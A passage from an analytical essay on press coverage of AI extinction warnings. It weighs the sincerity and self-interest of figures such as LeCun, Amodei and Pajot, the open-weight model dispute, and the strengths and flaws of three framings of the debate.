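European lawmaking in those months suggests a weaker effect. Members of the European Parliament approved their version of the EU's AI rules the day after LeCun's press event and two weeks after the extinction statement, so the warnings had not stopped them from regulating existing systems. One vote cannot show whether they would have done more without the warnings, but it is evidence against the idea that legislators can attend to only one kind of risk.

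Many of the people giving the warnings, including Hinton, were worried about both kinds of risk. Some remedies would address both. An outside audit can look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and a company liable for harm has a reason to prevent either. But money and parliamentary time are limited, so Mitchell's question about priorities remains even if everyone agrees that both kinds of risk are real. Pajot adds that the media paid least attention to AI's effects on the environment and inequality.

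### Whose interests the warnings serve

Pajot doubts that some of the warnings were sincere. Licences, mandatory declarations and pauses can slow competitors and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. He finds it incoherent that Altman and Elon Musk spoke of catastrophe while racing to build the technology they said they feared.

He also connects the warnings to ideology. Critics coined the word "tescrealism" for a cluster of overlapping movements that look forward to artificial general intelligence, including transhumanism, which seeks to enhance human beings through technology, and effective altruism, which seeks to determine how to do the most good. Alombert makes a related charge, drawing on the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who thought that talk of conscious machines hid the people making the decisions.

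The ideological charge is easy to apply too broadly. Effective altruism grew up largely around Oxford philosophers concerned with global poverty, but Pajot describes it as a product of Silicon Valley that was at first centred on AI, and treats "effective altruists" and "doomers" as near equivalents. Hinton's worries came from his own work on neural networks, and the history of a movement he did not found will not show whether he was right.

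A speaker's interest in a claim also does not settle whether it is true. A man who sells fire alarms may be right that the building is on fire. His trade is a good reason to check for smoke before believing him, but not to ignore his warning.

The same caution applies to LeCun. In 2023 he worked for Meta, which released its Llama models for others to download and adapt. Pajot lists Meta with IBM and Nvidia among the large companies that supported open models because they had fallen behind or stood to gain from an open market. Strict licensing would have threatened that strategy, so Meta had a commercial reason to welcome an eminent scientist who called the danger ridiculous. LeCun has kept the same view since leaving Meta, so his old salary is a weak explanation for it, but he now has his own company to promote.

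In November 2026 he made the accusation of self-interest himself. An old video had resurfaced in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned members of Congress about open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who downloads them can run the model. LeCun accused Amodei of spreading fear for years to obtain restrictions on such models, and called this a new form of "medieval obscurantism". Le Monde Informatique's *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d’Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d’IA* (2026) reported the dispute. (The publication is a trade title, separate from the newspaper *Le Monde*.)

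LeCun compared Amodei's approach to that of the Ottoman Empire, which he said had banned printing in Arabic so that the authorities could keep control of dogma. The comparison would suit a ban on open models, but Amodei had written in July that he did not support one and wanted safety checks for the most powerful systems. Checks can also become a barrier if they are expensive enough, so LeCun's worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but he would have to show that these checks would have that effect.

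His defence of open models is also hard to reconcile with his reassurance in Paris that an AI could be switched off, which assumed it would be running in a known data centre. Once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can run copies on their own machines, and nobody can switch them all off. Open models may still be worth the risk, since they spread power and let independent researchers inspect them, but their defenders need an argument for safety that doesn't depend on an off switch.

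### Three ways to tell the story

Presenting the dispute as a quarrel between doomers and sceptics takes seriously the central question of whether AI could end humanity, but it makes the two sides look more uniform than they are. People use "doom" for more than extinction, as Axios also noted, so a "doomer" might be nearly certain that everyone will die or might see only a modest chance that civilisation will collapse.

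The word "doomer" can also make a forecast sound like a psychological problem. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, the AI researcher François Chollet likened "AI doomers" to a cult. He had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years. To his credit, he was just as critical of those who had stopped because they expected AI to bring paradise. His concern for their wellbeing is understandable, but their decisions about saving are not evidence about AI. He also said that the AI of the time lacked intelligence and generality, a judgement that would be much harder to defend today.

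In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot treats the doomers' warnings as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties, more interesting for that reason than as a guide to policy. But the warnings aren't wrong just because stories about the end of the world are old. Stories about floods are old too, and engineers still build dykes because floods are a real danger.

Sorting people into camps can distort the warnings themselves. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) says two 2025 publications assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states a condition. The other is the scenario *AI 2027*, which has an alternative ending where developers slow down and people keep control. Both are alarming, but El Louadi's description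 omits that they leave room for people to avoid the disaster.

A headline can reverse which side appears to be winning. The survey behind Taylor's "almost half of CEOs" covered 119 executives at a Yale summit, of whom 42% said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were not worried. "Most CEOs unworried by AI" would have been an equally accurate headline. The explainer *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, in the version published by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, opened with warnings "coming from all angles", which gave little sense that LeCun and most of those executives disagreed.

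Setting future risks against present ones gives more space to Mitchell and to the people AI has already hurt, whom the quarrel over extinction tends to leave out. Ara's *The day that AI became the new villain of the movie* still used this framing in September 2026, contrasting the apocalypse "in capital letters" with a "low-intensity" extinction that had already begun. The framing works badly for events such as the July break-ins, which harmed companies and were also evidence about whether people can control more capable systems. A newspaper that covered them only as a present harm or only as a future risk would leave out part of the story.

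The third framing is whether the warnings are sincere or a form of publicity. It leads reporters to investigate funding, lobbying and share prices, which readers need to know about, and Pajot's study shows how much there is to find. But a warning can be both, as when an executive fears his product and also gains from sounding important. Uncovering the motive also doesn't establish whether the danger is real. And if reporters investigate only the people giving the warnings, readers will not learn that Meta had something to gain from LeCun's reassurance.

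It is unclear which of these framings Tual used, if any, or how she treated LeCun and Mitchell. Pajot cites a *Le Monde* article on the technological utopias behind AI, but Alexandre Piquard wrote it, not Tual. It was published on 13 June 2023, the day of LeCun's press event.
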